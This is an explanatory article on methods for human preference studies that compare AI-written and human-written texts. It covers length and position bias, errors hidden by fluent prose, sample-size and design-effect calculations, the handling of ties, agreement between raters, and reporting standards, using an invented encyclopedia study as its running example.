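Showing the articles in random order can't correct a bias toward a feature of the text itself, such as length. If raters like longer articles, the longer one benefits whichever side of the screen it appears on.

Adding a term to the earlier equation shows the difference:

log-odds of choosing the model's text = true preference ± position term + length term

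Suppose raters have no true preference, the position term is 0.5, and the model's article is always longer, which adds 0.62. The model's article then wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 53% when it comes second, for an average of 64%. Without the length term, the average would be 50%.

Adding more raters wouldn't remove a bias they share. With 300 independent judgements, the margin of error around that 64% is about five percentage points. With 30,000 it is about half a point, so the team would only become more certain of a misleading figure. Better pay won't remove the bias either if careful readers lean the same way as careless ones. High agreement doesn't rule it out, because raters who share a bias agree with one another. Citations, a recognisable machine style, fluency and a confident tone are also part of the text and can also sway raters.

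### When length deserves votes

An article on the Suez Canal that covers the 1956 crisis will probably be longer than one that omits it, and a reader could sensibly prefer the longer one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that raters preferred longer chatbot answers up to the point where repetition became a problem.

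Longer answers can also score higher because they are more complete. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), language models scored short answers against a list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with median correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But one group of answer sheets was more than twice as long as the other, yet their average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). The models were rewarding the points an answer covered, and among answers to the same question, those that covered more points were also longer. Human raters without a list of criteria may behave differently.

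Suppose the encyclopedia team finds that the longer article won 65% of the 300 votes. On 40 of the 100 topics, the two articles were within 10% of the same length, and the longer article won only 50% of the votes, and so did the model's article. On the other 60 topics, the longer article won 75% of the votes.

The model wrote the longer article on 46 of those 60 topics. It therefore gets half the votes on the 40 matched topics, three-quarters on the 46 where its article was longer, and a quarter on the 14 where it was shorter. That comes to 174 votes, the same 58% as before, even though the model has no advantage when the lengths match.

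Raters may have voted for extra information rather than length itself, since two articles of equal length are less likely to differ in how much information they contain. The matched topics may also be unusual. If both writers stopped at 600 words, there may have been little to say, and so little room for one article to be better. The team could have someone list the facts in each article. If the longer article wins only when it contains more facts, raters are probably responding to content.

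### Three ways to deal with length

The team can match the lengths when it generates the texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, the researchers gave the model a human writer's story prompt and told it roughly how many words to write. This approach assumes that one length suits both writers and that choosing a length isn't part of the skill under test. If a model without a target length would stretch a 1,500-word subject to 2,500 words, matching hides a fault that readers would notice.

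Models also miss the word counts they are given. When Yang and colleagues needed legal answers of a set length, they accepted the first complete answer that was within 5% of the target and longer than the answer it would be compared with. If an answer didn't qualify, they adjusted the requested word count and tried again. Taking the first acceptable answer is safer than picking the best of several, which would give the model extra chances.

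A second approach is to keep the original lengths and estimate what raters would have chosen if they had been equal. Yang and colleagues made such an estimate from the drop described earlier, from 70.3% to 43.7%, in their lawyers' preference for the "excellent" answer. They had set the length of the rewritten weaker answer so that it would exceed the excellent one by as much as it had previously fallen short. They then assumed that quality adds Q percentage points to an even split and that length adds or subtracts L:

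50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives 7.0 for Q and 13.3 for L. At equal lengths, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer 57% of the time. Length accounts for about two-thirds of that answer's original advantage, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 94%.

The calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it and, more doubtfully, that the rewriting changed only length.

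Many researchers would instead use a regression to estimate how the votes change with the difference in word count. The usual version assumes that a bigger difference has a bigger effect. That assumption may be wrong, because the lawyers chose the better answer 64% of the time when the gap was smallest (under about 340 words) and 66% when it was largest (over 960). They may have responded to which answer was longer and paid little attention to how much longer it was.

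A regression also needs enough pairs in which each source wrote the longer text. The weaker answer was longer in almost none of the lawyers' original comparisons, so no adjustment could have separated quality from length without new texts.

The third approach is to instruct raters. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a check in which raters could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the answers were tied on correctness and on how they handled the information supplied. This works only if raters can recognise the more correct answer and hold back their first impressions. These raters had a degree in a scientific or technical field and could see a reference answer. Raters judging prose have no reference answer, and if told to ignore length, they may not notice its influence, like the shoppers who denied that position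 had affected their choice of stockings.

For the encyclopedia study, matching lengths is the simplest choice, because the team is asking about prose and can use each reference article's length as the target. The team should still report separate win rates for pairs in which the model's article is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.

### Errors that fluent prose hides

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested whether raters penalise false statements. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 questions that needed no special knowledge. Some versions were correct, while others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and each kind was written at about 100 words and at about 50. Some errors were absurd, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

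The crowd raters were 377 Mechanical Turk workers with success rates of at least 99%. They had to wait 20 seconds before answering, and they saw every pair in both orders. Twenty "expert" raters judged a sample of 200 comparisons. These raters had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but weren't specialists in the topics.

Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one answer's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a tie counting as half a win. The ratings imply the following win rates for a 100-word answer with several major factual errors:

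| Opponent | Crowd raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer of about 100 words | 41% | 17% |
| Correct answer of about 50 words | 58% | 31% |

Crowd raters slightly preferred the correct answer when both answers were the same length, but slightly preferred the false one when the correct answer was half as long. Asking about accuracy separately didn't help much, since crowd raters scored short answers with major errors (955) almost as high on accuracy as correct short answers (963).

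Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone can also hide mistakes. They had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some of the texts cautious and others assertive. Crowd raters then marked whether each text contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Leaving out texts in which the model refused to answer, the results were:

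| Tone the model was told to use | Texts crowd raters marked as factually wrong | Texts the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd raters found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which had the most by the researchers' count. The researchers admit that their own judgements weren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing, but bias would have to be large to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

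These raters seem to have paid attention. In a similar experiment in the same study, raters marked down an answer to the wrong question more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues told the raters looking for errors to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and paid them 60 pence a pair. At the median wage of over £13 an hour, they had less than three minutes to read two texts and look for several kinds of error. An attention check can show that a rater read the text, but not that they looked anything up.

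The models in both studies are now old, and current ones make different mistakes. More recent work suggests that people still have trouble spotting AI mistakes. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees detected false statements by AI with 55% accuracy overall and 44.2% in complex clinical cases.

*DeepFact* (2026) had people with PhD-level knowledge of the subject check claims from long AI research reports. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences, for example to misstate the evidence or drop an important qualification. They concluded that experts working without assistance are unreliable at this task. Overall accuracy is a poor measure on its own here, because the hidden tests had four unsupported claims for every supported one and rejecting every claim would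 have scored 80%.

Those specialists only had to check claims. Raters choosing between two full-length articles also have to follow the argument and compare the style, so they will probably catch fewer errors. But none of these studies measured how often general readers notice a mistake while making that choice. The encyclopedia team could find out by planting one error in a few articles and counting how many raters mention it in their rationales. It should exclude votes on those articles from the win rate.

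Fluency sways raters even when both texts are accurate. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet they tended to assume the more readable text was human-written. A rater who wants to support human authors could therefore choose the AI-generated text by mistake.

### Nine features and 1.3 million choices

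Researchers can look for what sways people by measuring features of many texts and testing which ones predict the votes. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of long answers to about 300,000 questions. The preferences came from three existing collections: votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, votes on the chatbot site Chatbot Arena, and an earlier dataset of long answers that included Xu and colleagues' expert comparisons.

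The researchers sampled 5,074 pairs and used automated tools to score each answer on nine features. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted differences between the two answers.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
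| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that scores a point higher on coherence has a 64% chance of winning. A one-point lead in completeness gives a 60% chance, and a one-point lead in factuality only 51%.

This simple model correctly predicted 68% of the choices not used to fit it, while GPT-4o, given the full answers, predicted 69%. The sample is too small to show whether that difference is real. The remaining third may reflect individual taste, careless votes or qualities not covered by the nine features.

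The small weight on factuality may understate how much people care about facts, because the tool that measured it makes mistakes, and errors in measuring a feature usually push its weight towards zero. The answers may also have differed little in accuracy. People are unlikely to prefer irrelevant answers, so the negative weight on relevance may come from overlap between the features. Jahan and colleagues suggest that some long-winded answers scored well on relevance but still lost.

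About 70% of the sampled preferences came from forum votes, where nobody randomised the order of the answers or made sure that voters read both. The dataset does allow for the extra time that early comments have to collect votes, because it counts a comment as preferred to another when it was posted later but still scored higher. Even so, the weights are a better guide to what wins votes online than to what a paid, attentive rater would choose.

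### Removing the obvious faults

Researchers can try to remove defects instead of measuring them, so that only differences of taste are left. Ying, Li and colleagues did this in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) for WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs first released in 2025. Twenty models wrote stories, poems, speeches, reviews and other pieces. Automated screening discarded about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.

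Eleven raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, had eight hours of training, including practice on 50 texts with agreed scores. They scored each text separately from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers then used the scores to build pairs, keeping a pair if at least two of three raters favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths weren't too far apart.

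The two-out-of-three rule is weaker than it sounds, because if three people each have to choose between two texts, at least two will always agree. The rule excluded pairs here only because raters could give both texts the same score. The one-point gap probably removed more close calls. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6.

These rules favour pairs on which trained raters share a taste. If two readers loved a strange poem and a third hated it, the pair could be kept with the poem as the winner, but the third reader's view would be lost. A reader who enjoys predictable stories would also have learned in training to score them lower.

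Length may also still sway raters. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are much closer, at 962 and 792, so a small number of very long preferred texts account for much of the difference. Good stories may need more words, but anyone using the dataset to study taste should check how often raters preferred the longer text.

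Removing the obvious faults made the raters' choices much harder for programs to predict. Four conventional reward models, which are programs trained to predict preferences, averaged 52.7% accuracy, and general chatbots from 2025 averaged 53.9%. One reward model that wrote out its reasoning before deciding reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so the choices followed patterns that a program could learn.

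### The texts a study chooses

A team can influence its result before it recruits raters, through its choice of reference article. In the earlier example of merit scores, the model's article had a merit of 3 and the human article a merit of 2, so the model won 60% of the time. The same model's article would win 75% of the time against a weaker reference article with a merit of 1, and 40% of the time against a better one with a merit of 4.5.

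Human-written texts are not always strong references. Hosking and colleagues compared human-written texts, including professional news summaries, with texts from four 2023 models. Raters who judged only overall quality ranked the human texts third of the five sources, while raters who also looked for errors ranked them last.

Online answers vary even more. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers with real ones from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. People preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs but judged it more human-like in only 6.7%. The researchers drew the real answers from four levels of popularity and asked the model to match the level of the real answer it was paired with. The 60.4% therefore doesn't measure how a model asked for its best answer would compare with the most popular real ones.

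The encyclopedia team should decide how to choose reference articles before it reads any of the model's articles. If the encyclopedia's editors grade their articles, the team could use only the highly graded ones or report a separate win rate for each grade.

The mix of topics also affects the win rate. Suppose the model wins 62% of the time on well-documented topics and 42% on obscure ones, where it has less to draw on. With 80 well-documented topics and 20 obscure ones, it wins 58% overall. With 50 of each, it wins 52%. A team that picks topics its members have heard of will probably choose too many well-documented ones and inflate the model's win rate. Very easy topics can also hide a real difference, because when both articles are nearly faultless, raters have little reason to prefer either one and the result moves towards 50%.

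Using excerpts saves reading, but an excerpt can be better or worse than the whole article. Hosking and colleagues found that repetition became more common as texts got longer, and a rater who sees only the first 300 words will miss most of it. Suppose the model's openings win 65% of the time, but a quarter of the raters who chose them would change their minds after reading the rest. The win rate for whole articles would then be 49%.

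An excerpt from the middle may do the opposite. If the model defines its terms at the start and the excerpt begins after the definitions, the prose will seem more obscure than it is. The team can check for both problems by showing some raters whole articles, though it must also make sure they read to the end.

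## How many judgements are needed, and how should they be analysed and reported?

An unbiased study can still go wrong by chance. If 60% of readers prefer the model's article, a team that asks only ten of them will fail to find a majority for the model more than a third of the time.

### How many independent judgements?

Before collecting votes, the team should decide the smallest preference it wants to detect. It should also choose a significance level, which is the risk of reporting a preference when readers have none, and a level of power, which is the chance of detecting a real preference. Researchers usually set these at 5% and 80%.

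Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for pairwise comparisons. At those settings, it is:

judgements needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × margin²)

The margin is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. The other two figures come from the normal distribution, 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%. A true win rate of 60% has a margin of 0.1, so the formula gives 196 judgements. The figures below come from a slightly more exact version, which accounts for votes varying less at 60% than at 50%.

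| True win rate | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 58% | 305 | 407 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. The 300 judgements in the invented encyclopedia study are almost exactly enough to detect a true preference rate of 58%, but only if the votes are independent.

With 100 independent judgements, a team has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Lee stresses that failing to detect a difference isn't evidence that the texts are equally good. To argue that they are equally good, the team has to show that its confidence interval excludes any preference large enough to matter. An even split of 385 votes has a margin of error of five percentage points, so it would rule out win rates below 45% or above 55%.

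Small studies also exaggerate the preferences they find. With 50 votes, a result is significant only if one text gets at least 33, or 66%. If the model's true share is 55%, every significant result in its favour will overstate that share by at least 11 points.

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In one example, the model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that the full study needs 731 judgements for 90% power. But a pilot that small has a margin of error of 14 points, so the true figure could be from 42% to 70%, and at 70% about 60 judgements would be enough. It is safer to base the number of judgements on the smallest difference that would matter, and to use the pilot to time the task.

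The team should then stick to the number of votes it planned. If it tests the results after every 60 votes, up to 300, and stops as soon as they are significant, it has about a 14% chance of finding a preference that doesn't exist.

### When one rater casts many votes

Twenty votes from one person reveal less about readers in general than one vote each from twenty people, because a rater who dislikes the model's style will probably keep voting against it. The correlation between votes by the same rater measures how strong this tendency is. It is 0 if one vote doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if each rater always votes for the same source.

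The number of judgements needed rises by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (votes per rater − 1) × correlation

With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between votes from the same rater, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Detecting a true win rate of 60% then takes 563 judgements from 29 raters instead of 194 judgements, and detecting 55% takes about 2,270 judgements from 114 raters. A correlation of 0.1 isn't extreme. If the model wins 58% overall, this correlation means about two-thirds of raters have personal win rates between 42% and 74%.

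Asking the same raters for more votes soon stops helping. At this correlation of 0.1, votes from 15 raters can never be equivalent to more than 150 independent votes (15 / 0.1), however many pairs each rater judges. The encyclopedia team asks each rater for only four votes, which gives a design effect of 1.3, so its 300 votes are equivalent to about 231 independent votes.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show that researchers who ignore this can underestimate how many ratings they need. They used real ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one of which they had deliberately made worse. In one dataset, the same people had rated social-media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. Allowing for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four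 of the eight measures.

The researchers tried only certain totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be from two to ten times. Rating a comment is also a different task from choosing between articles, so the correlation between one rater's votes may be higher or lower for articles.

### Why more raters can't make up for too few topics

Votes on the same topic also tend to agree, because one of the two articles may be plainly better. If the three raters on each topic in the encyclopedia study always agreed, the study has only 100 independent results, one per topic. The margin of error around its 58% is then 9.7 points, so the true figure could be 50%.

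If the three raters on each topic always split two to one instead, the results vary so little from topic to topic that the margin of error is 2.9 points. Treating all 300 votes as independent would give a margin of 5.6 points in both cases.

The correlation between votes on the same topic roughly equals kappa, so the design effect can be calculated from kappa. The table assumes a kappa of 0.4, close to what trained writers reached on prompted text, and leaves out the correlation between votes by the same rater.

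| Topics | Raters per topic | Judgements | Equivalent number of independent judgements | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 167 | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 45 | 14.3 points |
| 20 | 1,500 | 30,000 | 50 | 13.7 points |

With 20 topics, multiplying the number of raters by 100 barely changes the margin of error. Even an unlimited number of raters would give only a 20% chance of detecting a true preference rate of 58%.

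Researchers in other fields make the same mistake. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most brain-scanning researchers would hesitate to compare five people with five others, yet many compare equally small sets of test items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a language model's score on a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Ignoring the shared passages reduced the score's calculated standard error, which is about half the margin of error, from 1.34 to 0.44.

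*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing? (2024)* seems to recommend the opposite, because it found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than covering more items. But it was comparing models against a pool of human raters, which requires a good estimate of how opinion divides on each item. A win rate doesn't require this because it is an average over topics.

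Votes hardly cluster by topic when users bring their own questions. On Chatbot Arena, Lee found that almost every vote on a given pair of models concerned a different question. That check didn't cover clustering from people who vote many times.

The encyclopedia team has to allow for correlation between votes that share a topic and between votes that share a rater. It can calculate the variance of the win rate with the votes grouped by topic, add the variance with the votes grouped by rater, and subtract the variance with no grouping. With a kappa of 0.4 and a rater correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.8 + 1.3 − 1 = 2.1. The 300 votes therefore give about as much precision as 143 independent votes, and the confidence interval around the 58% win rate runs from just under 50% to 66%.

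For 80% power, the team would need about 640 judgements, from 160 raters on 214 topics. At $4.40 each, the judgements would cost about $2,800. If general readers agree with one another much less, with a kappa of 0.1, about 460 judgements would be enough.

### What to do with ties

Suppose raters may declare a tie, and the model gets 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses in 100 judgements. Its win rate depends on how the team counts the ties.

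| Rule | Win rate of the model's text |
|---|---|
| A tie is half a win for each side | 60% |
| Leave ties out | 64% |
| A tie is a win for neither side | 45% |

Studies treat ties differently. *CoArena (2026)*, which ranks AI agents by people's votes, counts a tie as half a win. Ghosh and colleagues do the same when they turn votes into ratings, as did the WebGPT researchers. Lee leaves ties out. Chien, Wang and colleagues (*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows*, 2025) asked people to compare 300 pairs of news articles by journalists and models, and left out 17 ties before measuring how often a model judge made the same choices. *Ground, Iterate, Trace (2026)*, which compares automatic scores rather than human choices, counts a tie as a win for neither side. Both sides can then fall below 50%, as they do in that paper, with 45% and 25%.

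Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives the result we would expect if raters who saw no difference had to choose and did so at random. Leaving ties out gives the result among raters who had a preference. Both figures are reasonable, but a reader who sees only "64%" won't know that nearly a third of raters had no preference.

Dropping ties instead of counting them as half-wins changes the size of the win rate but not the strength of the evidence that it differs from 50%, because a tie favours neither side. With 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses, both rules require about 184 judgements, including ties, for 90% power. Lee calculates that, for one fairly close contest between chatbots, counting ties as halves raises the number of judgements needed from 186 to 300. But the 186 excludes ties, and the formula treats every vote as a full win or loss, which overstates the variance when some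 votes are halves.

Ties are more common when the texts are close in quality. Lee found a median tie rate of 11% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21% among the closest contests. When ties are frequent, *CoArena* recommends a statistical model that estimates the chance of a tie separately. It also lets people mark both results as unacceptable, and it counts these votes as ties in the ratings but records them separately. The encyclopedia team would benefit from the same option, because it would show whether a tie meant that both texts were excellent or that both were terrible.

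### What agreement does and doesn't show

A study with low agreement between raters often has a more certain win rate than one with high agreement. With three raters on each of 100 topics, 300 votes carry about as much information as 250 independent ones if kappa is 0.1, but only 115 if it is 0.8. Each additional rater adds more information when raters often disagree, so the team should spend the money on more topics if the raters nearly always agree, because the second and third then add little.

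Agreement also depends on which texts raters compare. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank reports by six research systems. Two experts made the same pairwise judgement 55.0% of the time across all six systems, 55.3% for the two best, and 73.1% for the best and worst. The raters and instructions were the same in all three cases, so readers can't compare agreement between studies without knowing how similar the texts were.

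The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues counted cases where one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner as disagreements. They report that giving these cases half-credit would raise agreement to 82.9%, but that can't be right. The experts disagreed on 45% of judgements, so half-credit could add at most 22.5 points, bringing agreement to 77.5%. The 82.9% would make sense if these cases counted as full agreement.

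Mei and colleagues point out that a single agreement figure can't separate real differences of taste from unclear instructions. Agreement does show how much the votes on a topic depend on which raters judged it. If 60% of all readers would prefer the model's article on a topic, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will still prefer the human article 35% of the time. The team can therefore trust an average over many topics much more than the result for any single topic.

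### Ranking systems and judging single answers

Hwang and colleagues saw this difference when they tested *ScholarQA-CS2*, a benchmark in which a language model scores research reports on relevance, coverage and two measures of citation quality. Their meta-evaluation checked whether these scores matched expert preferences. Five experts recruited on Upwork awarded gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports at a time, with ties allowed.

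Each three-way comparison took 45 to 50 minutes and cost about $25 at the average wage of $31 an hour. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which took at least 300 hours in total. Each ranking gives three pairwise choices, but they aren't independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

The researchers measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

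| | All comparisons | Comparisons on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ranking five systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Judging single answers | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful for checking a benchmark's ranking of whole systems, but not its scores on single answers. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of both the experts' individual tastes and the automated judge's mistakes.

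The evidence for the ranking of systems is weaker than a correlation of 1.00 suggests. Six systems make only 15 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.13. The researchers also left out Elicit after seeing that the benchmark ranked it second and the experts ranked it fifth. They suspect that converting every report to the same format made Elicit's reports harder to read. That is plausible, but removing the worst mismatch will raise almost any correlation.

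An overall preference was also a poor guide to particular qualities. In a smaller test, four experts judged 60 pairs of reports on subjects close to their own. The benchmark's coverage score matched their overall preference 25% of the time, but their separate ratings of coverage 58% of the time.

Preferences on single texts can also be unstable because a model writes something different each time. Ghosh and colleagues showed raters a news article with five pairs of summaries, all by the same two models. Across 100 articles, raters picked the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. That figure is compatible with a strong preference, because a rater who prefers one model in 86% of pairs will choose it all five times only 46% of the time. A rater choosing at random would pick the same model every time in about 6% of cases.

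The researchers traced much of the inconsistency to how similar the models' texts were. Their measure, separability, is the similarity among the more consistent model's own summaries minus the similarity between the two models' summaries. If these similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, separability is 0.4. Most raters switched between models when separability was 0.2 or less, but fewer than half did when it was around 0.4.

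Ghosh and colleagues recommend collecting more judgements where separability is high, but warn that filtering out the rest could introduce bias. This bias would be serious in the encyclopedia study, because dropping topics on which the two articles were much alike would remove the closest comparisons and make readers' preferences look stronger. The team could instead have the model write a separate article for each of the three raters on a topic, so that the result depends less on one draft that happened to be good.

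### What published studies leave out

Readers can check very little of this in most papers. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details in each of the 284 papers in their review and gave credit for any mention, however brief.

| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of samples judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for raters | about 50% |
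| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| Filtering of poor-quality data | 6% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

Mei and colleagues would expect a typical study to report 15 or 16 of the 20 details, but more than half of the papers reported seven or fewer. Some researchers may have paid well or filtered their data without mentioning it, but readers can't tell whether a study was careful if the paper doesn't describe what was done.

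The median number of raters was three. If three raters make all the judgements, and votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, their judgements carry no more information than 30 independent ones, however many they make. A study that small could reliably detect a preference among readers in general only if the true win rate were about 75% or higher.

Mei and colleagues describe their own study in a sample paragraph to show that researchers can report the essentials briefly. The paragraph reports 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section reports 81% and 0.51. Readers need the data to correct such errors, which even careful researchers make.

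### What a study should publish

- **Recruitment and pay:** where the raters came from, which filters they passed, how many took part, how much they earned and in what form, and how long they actually took.
- **Instructions:** the full wording of every question, in order, with screenshots of the pages raters saw.
- **Texts:** both articles as raters saw them, the originals before citation removal, and the rules for choosing topics and reference articles.
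- **Individual votes:** one row per judgement, with an anonymous code for the rater, the topic, which article came first, the choice or tie, the time taken and the rationale.
- **Exclusions:** the rules, when the team wrote them, how many votes for each source they removed, and the win rate with and without those votes.
- **Sample size:** the smallest preference the team wanted to detect, the correlations it assumed, and the numbers of topics, raters and judgements.
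- **Results:** wins, ties and losses as separate counts, the win rate in each order, agreement between raters, and a confidence interval that allows for repeated topics and raters.
- **Blinding:** how often raters guessed correctly which article a machine wrote.
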